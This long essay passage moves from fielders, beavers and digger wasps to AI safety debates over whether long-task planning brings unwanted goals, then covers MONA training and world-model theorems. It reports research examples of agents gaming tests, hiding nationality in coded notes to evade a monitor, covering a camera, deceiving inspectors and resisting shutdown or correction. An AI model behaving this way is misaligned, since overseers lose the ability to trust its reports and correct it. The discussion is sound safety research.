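Catching a high ball seems to require prediction, because the fielder has to reach the right place before the ball does. In *Catching a Baseball* (1968), the physicist Seville Chapman found a way to do without it. Suppose a ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed *u* and flies straight towards a fielder who is standing exactly where it will land. Let *α* be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If air resistance is ignored, then at time *t*

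tan *α* = *gt* / 2*u*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Since *g* and *u* are constant, the tangent of the angle rises at a steady rate for the whole flight.

A ball hit with horizontal and vertical speeds of 20 metres per second lands about 82 metres away after about four seconds. For a fielder at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises by about 0.25 every second. For a fielder ten metres too close, it rises by about 0.29 in the first second, 0.35 in the second and 0.72 in the third. Ten metres too far back, the rises shrink from 0.21 to 0.18 to 0.11. So the fielder can run back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. A fielder who keeps the rise steady will meet the ball without knowing its speed or where it will land.

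Chapman showed only that the method would work. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes tested whether people use it in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?* (1996). They filmed skilled fielders running to catch balls from a machine and found that the fielders adjusted their speed so that the tangent rose almost steadily. The fielders also tended to arrive at the same time as the ball, whereas people who had worked out the landing point could have run straight there and waited.

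Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed a different rule in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (1995). They argued that fielders run so that the ball's image rises in a straight line against the background, which also explains why they often take a curved path to balls hit to one side. Shaffer and others later reported that dogs chasing frisbees do something similar. The third account, which is the intuitive one, is that fielders predict the ball's flight using an internal model of how balls move.

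All three accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths, so it is hard to tell them apart by watching ordinary fielding. In *Catching Fly Balls in Virtual Reality* (2009), Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren changed a virtual ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, in ways that are impossible for a real ball, and recorded where people ran. The results fitted the steady-rise rule, but not the straight-line rule or prediction of the landing point.

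Other skills do involve prediction, though over very short times. Michael Land and Peter McLeod tracked the eyes of cricket batsmen in *From Eye Movements to Actions* (2000) and found that the eyes jump ahead to where the ball is about to bounce. This prediction, which reaches less than a second ahead, counts against the strongest form of Brooks's view, that skilled movement needs no model of anything, but it falls far short of the long horizon that the planning claim requires. A captain who positions the fielders before the ball is bowled has to look further ahead than a fielder does while running.

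### Beavers

Building a beaver dam takes much longer than making a catch, and beavers may go on repairing one for years. In the 1960s, the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers that had never seen a dam, and they still built dams. When he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they piled building material against the source of the sound, although there was no leak to stop. He reported the results in *Observations and Experiments on the Ethology of the European Beaver* (1971).

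A beaver that puts sticks and mud wherever it hears running water will repair breaches soon after they open and end up with a deep pond despite floods and fallen trees. In Soares's behaviourist sense, this beaver wants a pond. Because it handles each leak separately, repairing a thousand leaks over the dam's lifetime takes no more foresight than repairing one.

Later observers found beavers more flexible than the loudspeaker experiments suggest. In *Animal Minds* (1992), the zoologist Donald Griffin described beavers adapting their repairs to unusual damage, and argued that they may think about the results of their work. Wildlife managers see the same flexibility when they run a pipe through a dam to lower the pond. Beavers find the open end and block it, so managers cage the intake and place it underwater, well away from the dam, where the flow is hard to notice. Beavers then often fail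 to stop the leak, even though the water has fallen. They evidently use several cues, but if they could infer a hidden drain from a shrinking pond, hiding those cues should work less well than it does.

### The digger wasp

The best-known example of insect rigidity is the female digger wasp *Sphex*, which stocks a burrow with paralysed crickets for her young. She leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. The story goes that if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and that she once did this forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and computers, coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years.

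In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) traced the story back and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who devised the test, reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Most cognitive scientists took their version from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge left out a different result from the American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham, which came immediately after the story in his probable source. The Peckhams' wasp changed her routine after four moves on two of the test days and after seven on another.

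In later tests, the number of repetitions varied between species and between individuals. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from one species before the wasps changed their routine, and Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from a related one. In the most systematic study, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

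The wasp's repeated visits to its burrow may also be less stupid than they look. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they come out facing the cricket, which makes going in part of how they grab it. Brockmann thought that putting the prey back in position helped to stop it jamming in the tunnel. Keijzer concludes that the story misrepresents wasps, and that people kept repeating it because it is so striking. Keijzer's list of publications that contain the story includes a 2002 work by Brooks.

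The correction weakens the wasp as an example for both sides of the dispute over planning. Wasps are no longer a good example of creatures without foresight breaking down at the first disturbance, but they are also poor models for a machine like Herbert, because they remember much more. Baerends found that a wasp looks after several nests at once, each at a different stage. She inspects a nest in the morning, and how much food she brings depends on what she found there. He switched the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that one inspection affected her behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next.

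A wasp can remember yesterday's visit without predicting tomorrow's, and none of these experiments shows one looking far ahead. One of Teschner's wasps had a nest on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times when she let go of it to turn round. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs as she turned. She may have foreseen that this would work, or she may have varied her grip until something did. Either way, she was solving an immediate problem and could try again after each failure.

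### Kirsh's reply

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He understood Brooks and his allies to claim that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, only the kinds of control people share with insects. Kirsh accepted much of this. He put walking, juggling and tying shoelaces at one end of a continuum and chess and mathematics at the other, and left open where to draw the line.

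His objection was that Brooks's method works only when the present situation, as the creature senses it, is enough to determine what to do next. In many ordinary activities it is not:

- taking precautions against something that has not happened yet;
- acting with other people, whose behaviour one has to anticipate;
- following a new recipe, or using advice that somebody gave earlier;
- solving small practical problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs or how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in another pot.

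These are all ordinary situations, and a kitchen robot would meet the last of them every day. The robot cannot look for a gap for the pot, because the gap does not exist until someone makes it. Moving containers at random might eventually produce one, but a robot that can represent how the shelf would be after moving the milk will make one sooner. Kirsh argued that concepts are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, and greatly reduce the computation needed for others.

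Kirsh's argument is a strong reply to the claim that the world can always serve as its own model, because the world contains only what is there now. It gives weaker support to the claim that physical skill requires long-term planning. A robot might need to think of a pot that isn't there, and look a few seconds ahead, without ever planning the whole evening. Theorists have since tried to prove that reliable success at long tasks requires a world model, a stronger claim than any Kirsh made.

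People also use visible things to represent absent ones. A cook pins up a shopping list, and a surveyor drives pegs into the ground where the piles of a bridge will go. A machine that puts a pile at every peg responds to something it can see, even though the bridge does not exist yet. It can work without planning of its own only as long as the pegs are in the right places.

### How far the position reaches

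Brooks's view is strongest for tasks where the agent can sense what it needs as it acts, mistakes are easy to correct, and evolution or practice has had many chances to tune the response. A fielder can see the ball throughout its flight and correct a wrong step a moment later. A beaver can hear the leak and needs only another load of mud to fix a poor repair. Much kitchen work is like this, and so are many of the jobs for which companies now train robot policies on recorded demonstrations.

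Designing a bridge is different in all these respects. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and twisted apart that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Before the bridge was built, a machine at the site could not have observed how the deck would move in such a wind, and once the deck was moving, it was too late to choose a stiffer one. The engineers had to predict the motion, and they got it wrong. A better model would have helped them, but quicker reactions would not.

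Most large projects mix the two kinds of work, and roboticists in the 1990s built controllers that combined them too. A fast reactive layer kept the robot upright and clear of obstacles, a slow planner decided what to do next, and a layer between them turned the planner's decisions into sequences of behaviours. In such a robot, manual skill is weak evidence of how far ahead the planner looks. The same arm could work with a planner that plans only the next dish or with one that schedules the whole building site.

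## The case that planning can stay within the task

People who hold the third position accept that a large building site requires planning months ahead, and that a machine may one day do this alone. But they deny that planning ahead gives the machine any interest in outcomes nobody asked for. Some of their reasons are about what planning is, and others are about how people train machines to plan.

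### Planning for whoever asks

Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares in the comments on the 2023 post. He thought it unclear whether a system that is good at working out which action would most increase X wants X. Someone can test this by asking it which action would most increase Y. If it answers equally well, it is skilled at predicting consequences, and the person asking supplies the target.

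A contractor might ask a planning system for the quickest way to finish a bridge, and a rival might later ask it for the surest way to delay the same bridge. A system that only plans would help both, while one with its own goal of getting the bridge built would have a reason to give the rival bad advice. The system that only plans could still do a lot of harm, but it would do so by helping the person who asked.

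Christiano objected mainly to Soares's use of the word "want". Soares defined a system as wanting an outcome if it keeps finding ways to reach it despite obstacles. A language model already does this when prompted, since it will suggest a way round each new obstacle. Its owner can change what it wants by typing a different prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can neither choose nor test for. Christiano thought Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between the two meanings. Long tasks require the weaker kind of wanting almost by definition, but only a machine with the stronger kind has a reason to undermine its owner's controls.

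This seems right as a criticism of the step from finishing long tasks to resisting shutdown. If a planner takes its target from its latest instructions, an owner who changes his mind gives it a new target. The criticism does not refute Soares's other claim, that training may leave a machine with a target nobody chose, but that claim needs its own evidence.

Soares had argued in an earlier comment that nobody can get a long plan out of a question-answering system all at once. He expected that such a system might find no plan, run out of time and memory, or offer a plan that involves running another reasoning machine during the work, which only moves the problem to that machine. The fourth possibility was that it would ask for each new observation and return one action at a time, usually for reasons that people could not follow. In that case, he thought, calling it an oracle only reassures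 people who ought to be worried. Another commenter saw no difficulty in asking the system again after every surprise, since each time it might have no goal beyond answering the current question well.

### The model and the loop around it

In practice, people usually automate the questions by putting the model inside a *scaffold*, ordinary software that prompts it for a plan, carries out the steps, reports what happened and prompts it again. Kokotajlo, who took Soares's side in the discussion, held that a model in a scaffold does want things to some degree. He agreed that it would be very safe if people could see and control what it wanted, but said this would still count as wanting. He preferred to establish first that systems that carry out long tasks also want things, and then to argue about whether people would still be able to see what future systems wanted.

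Another commenter imagined a model that has no goals about the outside world on its own, but steers the world quite effectively when combined with a scaffold. As problems get harder, people have a reason to let the combined system handle more of the obstacles, because that is more efficient. If they keep doing this, the system could become dangerous even though nobody trained a network with goals of its own.

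Christiano's allies thought the source of the persistence mattered a great deal. Engineers write the scaffold and can read the instructions it passes on. One commenter compared the model to a short-sighted employee under a manager who cares about the long run. A defender of Soares objected that companies work because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Employees in such a company do want things, but a bricklayer who wants the foreman to be pleased on Friday has no reason to falsify a soil report so that the bridge opens in four years.

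The comparison holds only while the scaffold supplies most of the agent's persistence. Developers can also train the whole agent on long tasks by *reinforcement learning*, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The model itself may then learn to persist, without any engineer having written that behavior. Christiano's allies in the thread conceded that their argument would be much weaker for agents trained this way.

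Christiano thinks a system that earns high reward across many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that went along with reward throughout its training. He expects this to become more common as systems become more competent, but he doesn't tie it to long tasks. If he is right, a robot trained on many thousands of short, varied chores might be more of a concern than a scheduling program that plans years ahead for one kind of bridge.

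Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked Soares for a prediction that would distinguish his theory from others. Turner himself expected AIs to manage long tasks, including writing the books full of foreshadowing that Soares had mentioned, without *cross-situational* goals, which a system carries from one situation to the next. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs would write novels that won at least half of their blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookstore. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, AIs about as tool-like as GPT-4, then a leading language model, could do it.

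The contest's deadline has passed, but the contest could never have settled the argument, because both sides could accept that an AI had written a good novel and still disagree about whether it wanted anything. Turner admitted that he did not know how to measure how tool-like a system is in a way that Soares would accept. One commenter thought the difference between tools and agents was about as poorly understood as the difference between living and non-living matter, and that nobody could yet make precise predictions about it. Turner replied that he only needed a bet that people could judge, perhaps by polling researchers on how much a system seemed to want things. A novel is also a weak test of Soares's claim about obstacles, because a novelist can fix a problem by revising earlier chapters, an option a builder doesn't have after ordering steel too late.

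### Goals that come with a context

Ngo thinks that even a machine with a goal of its own may hold that goal in a limited form. In 2020, a year before his dialogue with Yudkowsky, he broke agency down into six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
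- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their results.
- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice.
- Coherence: all its parts work towards the plan it has chosen.
- Flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these abilities. A satellite navigation system has a little of the third, since it sends drivers around traffic jams. A machine running a bridge project alone would need a lot of planning and flexibility, but its sensitivity to distant effects could be limited to the project. Ngo argued that these abilities would not simply emerge as a system became more intelligent, and that developers would have to select for them in training.

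Ngo wrote in a later exchange that someone who wants to put a cup on a table has in mind a particular cup, a particular table and a certain range of actions. If it turned out that they had to bring about world peace first, they would leave the cup where it was rather than adopt world peace as an instrumental goal. Ngo thought this was because concepts are tied to contexts and a thinker can tell when the context has changed beyond recognition, not because the person has good values.

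Similarly, a person who wants a coffee could order ten to be 1 per cent more certain that at least one arrives. They might decide against it because of the cost, but it's just as likely that the idea would never occur to them, because they are trying to get a coffee, not to maximise the probability of having one. Russell's coffee robot and Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips are both trying to maximise the probability of success. Without that goal, the robot has much less reason to disable its off switch, and the paperclip maker can stop counting its paperclips.

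It is harder to say which sort of goal training produces. Ngo imagined an AI that earns reward for every maths problem it solves and never gets a chance to seize more computers during training. Its trainers may have given it the goal of solving problems by any means or the goal of solving them by thinking, and its record in training would look the same either way. For jobs such as managing one particular factory, he found the limited goal more natural, though he was quite unsure. But he also saw human evolution as a reason to expect wider goals. Humans evolved in small groups, with no selection for caring about events centuries away, yet some try to change the whole world permanently. And he expected developers to aim for wide goals on purpose, since an AI that runs a company would have to weigh effects across the world over years.

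Ngo's shrug is also in tension with the reliability that Soares says long tasks demand. A machine that gives up on one setback in a hundred will abandon about 39 per cent of projects that contain fifty setbacks. If giving up were its only option, there would seem to be strong pressure to train the shrug away. But the machine can instead stop and ask its owner when it reaches the edge of what it takes its task to be. It would then ask about once every two projects, which is a small burden. The pressure would be much greater if nobody could answer the machine in time.

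### Consistency without a wider goal

Omohundro argued that machines would become more consistent, and many readers concluded from this that any sufficiently capable machine would end up pursuing outcomes in the world. Rohin Shah, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, objected in 2018 that consistency alone does not require this.

Take any robot at all, and let *h* be the complete history of what it observes and does. Define a utility function by

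*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the robot's policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets an expected utility of 1 by following its policy. This is the highest possible value, so the robot perfectly maximises expected utility, even if all it does is twitch. The same construction works for a robot that tidies a kitchen and then sits still, and for one that lets its owner switch it off. Describing a machine as an expected utility maximiser therefore rules out no behaviour unless someone also specifies what sort of thing its utility depends on.

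Omohundro's argument constrains an agent only if we assume that the agent cares about states of the world. His traveller, who circles between three cities, is wasting her time only if she cares which city she is in, and she may simply enjoy riding trains. The assumption is easy to overlook in physical tasks. The owner of a kitchen robot defines success as a state of the kitchen, but that doesn't mean the robot has a preference about that state, let alone that it has no other preferences. Shah accepted that people might build goal-directed machines anyway because such machines would be useful.

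Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, looked for a planner that cares about more than states of the world. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), he agreed with Yudkowsky that a machine that cares only about the distant future will tend to resist correction, and that one that doesn't care about the future at all will not accomplish much. But people care about the future and about other things too. Someone can want to finish a bridge and also want to be the sort of engineer who tells the inspector the truth. The second preference is a constraint in Gillen and Barnett's sense.

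Byrnes suggested a machine that judges each plan by two tests: how well it would work, and how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. A plan to deceive an inspector might do well on the first test and badly on the second. He considered whether such a machine would rewrite itself to drop the second test. It would have to plan the rewrite first, and that plan would score very badly on the second test. This is a good answer if the machine has learned the idea of human control correctly. If it has learned only something close to that idea, a strong planner will sooner or later find plans that fit the machine's version but not its owner's. Byrnes also recognised that the machine might lose out to rivals that judge plans only by their results.

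### From chess to the galaxy

Soares and Yudkowsky also reply that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whoever or whatever produces them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out the argument. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them. An honest oracle that merely read out plans from the top of the list would therefore read out dangerous ones, and people might have to go through a great many to find one that was both effective and safe.

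In the comments, Ngo asked readers to go through the argument again and replace "cure cancer" with something else each time:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the USA
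- H: solve the alignment problem
- I: take over the galaxy

The wording fits all nine versions equally well, but version A is clearly wrong, since chess programs find winning plans without harming anyone. Ngo thought B was very likely wrong too and guessed the same of C, but he was willing to concede I. Something must therefore change between C and I, and the argument doesn't include an account of what changes or whether curing cancer comes before or after that change.

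Several people tried to supply the missing condition. One proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it, whereas founding a large company is hard and entangled. Ngo asked why the threshold should be at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knew where the threshold was, but thought that running a company that makes a real product in a crowded industry must be beyond it, because a machine that can outwit its competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

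Others argued that even planning for a chess game could be unsafe. An oracle searching for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster might advise its user to ask him how his trip to Madrid went, so that he realises someone knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo did not dispute that a very powerful and highly agentic machine would do such things, but he pointed out that it would do them on almost any task, so its behaviour doesn't show which tasks are dangerous. He was asking how agentic the *first* AI able to do each task would be. Evolution shaped humans to gain power far more than it shaped them to do mathematics, and they took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis. Ngo hoped that AIs might develop these abilities in the opposite order, and be strong at science while still weak at anything like taking over the world.

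Entanglement with the real world is not a sufficient condition by itself. Clearing a table is completely entangled with the real world, yet a robot can do it without any interesting plan. Building a bridge is harder, but human engineers regularly do it without taking control of the steel industry. Dangerous bridge plans may well outnumber safe ones, but a machine that learned from records of real projects would start from plans people have used rather than search all possible plans evenly. Where there are no such records, as with Yudkowsky's nanosystem, the machine would have much less to start from, so the argument about the space of plans is stronger.

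### The stadium builder

A 2025 post, *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, makes a similar complaint about probabilistic reasoning. Diagnostic dilution is the post's term for replacing a precise description with a vaguer one that is also true, and then reasoning only from the vaguer one. For example, the number of children a stranger has is a non-negative 32-bit integer, and almost all such integers are larger than a million. Concluding from this that the stranger probably has more than a million children would be a mistake, because it ignores the more precise description, "a number of children".

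Let *X* be the statement that an AI system builds football stadiums on its own, *Y* that it shows many goal-directed behaviours, and *A* that it tries to eliminate agents that threaten it. *X* leads to *Y*, because a stadium builder must deal with unreliable suppliers and negotiate over planning permission. Instrumental convergence is supposed to show that *P*(*A* | *Y*) is high. But the relevant probability is *P*(*A* | *X*), and a stadium builder can do everything its job requires without eliminating anybody. To infer that *P*(*A* | *X*) is also high, the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that smart systems with some features of agency will acquire the others. *The Problem*, the MIRI introduction that the post criticises, ought to have stated and defended that premise.

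One critic worked out how unusual the stadium builder would have to be. If *X* is a special case of *Y*, then

*P*(*X* | *Y*) ≤ *P*(not *A* | *Y*) / *P*(not *A* | *X*).

Suppose that 99 per cent of goal-directed systems are dangerous but only half of stadium builders are. The right-hand side is then 0.01 / 0.5, so stadium builders can make up at most 2 per cent of goal-directed systems. The critic thought this implausible, because systems that complete long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed systems. The post's author replied that the condition is easy to meet, because convergence arguments cover agents with every conceivable goal, and only a tiny fraction of those agents do any particular useful job. The algebra is correct, but the two disagreed about which population to count. The author is right if the population is every possible agent. The machines that companies actually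 build are a more useful population, but nobody has measured what share of them are dangerous.

Other defenders of MIRI raised more practical objections. One was that a builder that had learned to put up stadiums regardless of the law might threaten the mayor to get a permit. The author answered that the example assumes only that the machine builds stadiums, and nothing about what it wants. Another objection was that building a stadium comes to an end, whereas a machine told to run one for maximum income would always have a use for more money and influence. This seems a real limit on the example, because plenty of physical work, such as keeping a port or a power grid running, is never finished.

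The author offered some evidence from software agents, though it is at best suggestive about robots. Coding assistants sometimes cheat on the tests that check their work, so they seem to want code that passes. Someone who really wanted that could also talk users into easier specifications or persuade them to ask for code they did not need. The author had used these assistants extensively and never seen either behavior. This is only one person's experience up to 2025, but these behaviors are worth looking for because they would distinguish a system that pursues passing code beyond its assigned job from one that only cuts corners within it.

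### Splitting the work

The person who gave the stadium example thought that a real stadium builder might consist of many systems, with a project manager directing a legal team and a construction team that had each done well on smaller jobs. Eric Drexler had developed this idea at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service would develop new services, so the collection could become more capable than people at almost everything without any single agent pursuing long-term goals.

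For a bridge, one service might survey the ground and several others propose designs. Another would be rewarded for finding faults in those designs, and people would choose among the ones that held up. The four-year plan would be a schedule that people could read and amend. The system pouring concrete on a given day would have no goal involving the opening date. Many robots already separate planning from control for ordinary engineering reasons, although that does not by itself limit the planner.

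A system that sees only its own part of the work may not notice when the whole is harmful. For example, a service that cuts diamonds to order will cut them for a weapon as readily as for a ring. Dividing the work also requires somebody to know what the parts are. One reply to *MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* was that people can break the building of a stadium into parts because they have built so many, whereas for a task beyond human ability the AIs would have to invent the parts and create other AIs to do them. The result might be a large tangle of systems that nobody understood. Dividing the work also slows it down, since work can wait for a person at every boundary between services, and a competitor could be tempted to give the whole job to one agent.

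### Rewarding one step at a time

A developer who wants one agent for the whole job can still change what its training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for good results that follow it, however long afterward they come, so training can teach the agent to take a step whose only purpose is to fool the overseer later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to remove that incentive.

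An ordinary agent in situation *s* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected future rewards,

where *r* is the reward for the present step. A MONA agent learns to maximise

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this judgement before seeing what the action leads to. The agent still learns to take steps that are useful later, but only those whose value the overseer can foresee.

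Suppose a robot earns one point for each box it delivers, but a camera stops it after the first. If it covers the camera, it earns nothing for that step and two points afterwards. If it just delivers a box, it earns one point and is stopped. Ordinary training therefore favours covering the camera. Under MONA, the later points don't count, and an overseer who sees no use in a trip to the camera doesn't approve it, even without realising that covering the camera is a trick. Covering the camera then earns nothing, so training favours delivering the box, which still earns one point.

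Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about these incentives. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one only for its present state, immediate reward and approval. They then compared the two methods in three environments, each designed so that ordinary training would go wrong:

| Environment | Agent | What ordinary training taught | What the designers wanted |
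|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests for a program, then the program | Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | Write varied tests that capture the problem |
| Reviewing loan applications under a monitor that looks for mentions of nationality | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Hide the applicant's nationality in coded notes and use it to decide | Decide without using nationality |
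| Moving blocks on a simulated grid watched by a camera | Small reinforcement learning agents | Block the camera, then score twice | Score with one block |

In the first environment, the agent earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost any program that returned that answer would pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. The plots show ten training runs for each method. Ordinary training also produced tricks in the loan and grid environments, and MONA prevented them without anyone needing to detect them. Overseers with better foresight produced better agents, although even noisy judgements could work well.

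MONA shortens the period over which training rewards an agent, but doesn't limit how far ahead the agent can plan. Language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and a MONA agent could likewise follow a plan that runs for months. Training just doesn't reward it for a scheme whose point its overseer cannot see. This is about as close as any existing method comes to what the third position needs, but the evidence is slight for tasks as long as building a bridge. Both language-model test environments last only two steps, and the longer test environment is a toy grid.

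The method also leaves several ways for an agent to go wrong. It does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the overseer, and the theorem implies that the agent has a reason to make its actions look more useful than they are. An agent may also have learned a tendency to scheme in another part of its training. Each step must be short enough for someone to judge, but a robot arm makes too many small corrections every second to judge one by one. A developer would probably have to treat placing a whole beam as one step and let the arm learn from results within it.

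MONA can also make an agent perform worse. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer judging that move in advance would have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would have learned not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for present systems, because they think these systems can't yet do enough harm to justify the loss in performance. They see it as a method to understand before training agents whose strategies people can't follow.

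On a construction project, the same restriction could have worse consequences than a lost game. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge thought its slender deck was safe, so an agent trained on their approval would have had no reason to propose a stiffer one. After the collapse, they could have changed what they approved. But the more closely approval follows results, the more an agent gains by manipulating the results its overseers see. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues found that basing approval on outcomes can bring back the multi-step tricks.

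## Does success at long tasks require an internal model and lookahead?

Kirsh argued that some physical tasks require a robot to represent things it cannot see. A stronger claim is that any agent able to succeed at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*, and present it as an answer to Brooks's idea that the world can serve as its own model. Showing that an agent plans requires further evidence, because it could have a model of the world without using it to look ahead. Other researchers have looked for plans directly, inside networks that solve puzzles and play board games.

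### The theorem

The theorem treats the world as a *controlled Markov process*. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent sees the state and picks one of a finite number of actions, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

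A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which is a state the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence or be alternatives to each other. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repairs take five steps, the goal has a depth of five.

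The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is reasonably competent, which they define with a *regret bound*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would finish a job 60 per cent of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must finish it at least 54 per cent of the time.

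The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a kitchen robot keeps hold of a wet plate in 70 per cent of its attempts, and that an observer wants to discover this figure from the robot's choices alone. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

- raise the left arm, then try to grip the plate 100 times and hold it at most *k* times;
- raise the right arm, then try to grip the plate 100 times and hold it more than *k* times.

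The robot's first movement shows which alternative it is trying for, so the observer can stop there and ask again with a different *k*. The robot should raise its right arm when *k* is 50, because it will almost certainly hold the plate more than 50 times, and its left arm when *k* is 90. An ideal robot changes arms when *k* reaches 70, from which the observer can infer that it holds the plate about 70 times in 100. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

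A less than ideal robot may change arms too early or too late, but not by much. If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* is the observer's estimate, then

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

A bet on 100 attempts has a depth of 201, since each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first movement adds one. For the wet plate, with *p* = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Attempts | Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
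|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

A robot that achieves very deep goals even a tenth as often as it could must have a fairly accurate model. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the plate shatters once in a thousand attempts, the bound on the model's error at a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the true probability, so the robot could act as if plates never shattered and still meet the condition.

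Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. With bets of depth 50, the average error was about 0.16 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and about 0.03 for agents that had learned from 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for them, but the procedure worked well on average. Because these agents planned with explicit world models, the experiment tests the recovery procedure but isn't evidence that other kinds of agent acquire models.

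The result is different for agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot estimate any of the probabilities, however roughly, from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If a firm grip holds a plate more often than a light one, the agent should use the firm grip whether the two rates are 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8 per cent.

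Goal depth is the number of sub-goals in a goal, which is different from how long the task takes. "Eventually have a tidy kitchen" is a single sub-goal, so its depth is one even if the job takes an hour, and the theorem gives no guarantee at a depth of one. The goals also have no deadline, so if every state can be reached from every other, a robot moving at random would eventually reach a state where the kitchen is tidy. Owners want the kitchen tidy by a certain time, such as dinner, and having to finish in time is one of the main reasons to plan.

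### Chance, hidden states and simpler goals

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that sometimes chooses at random still reveals the probabilities if its failure rate is below one half. Above that, it could decide every bet by coin toss and still meet the condition, so its choices would carry no information. For the wet plate, with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, allowing randomness raises the largest possible error from about 0.05 to about 0.07.

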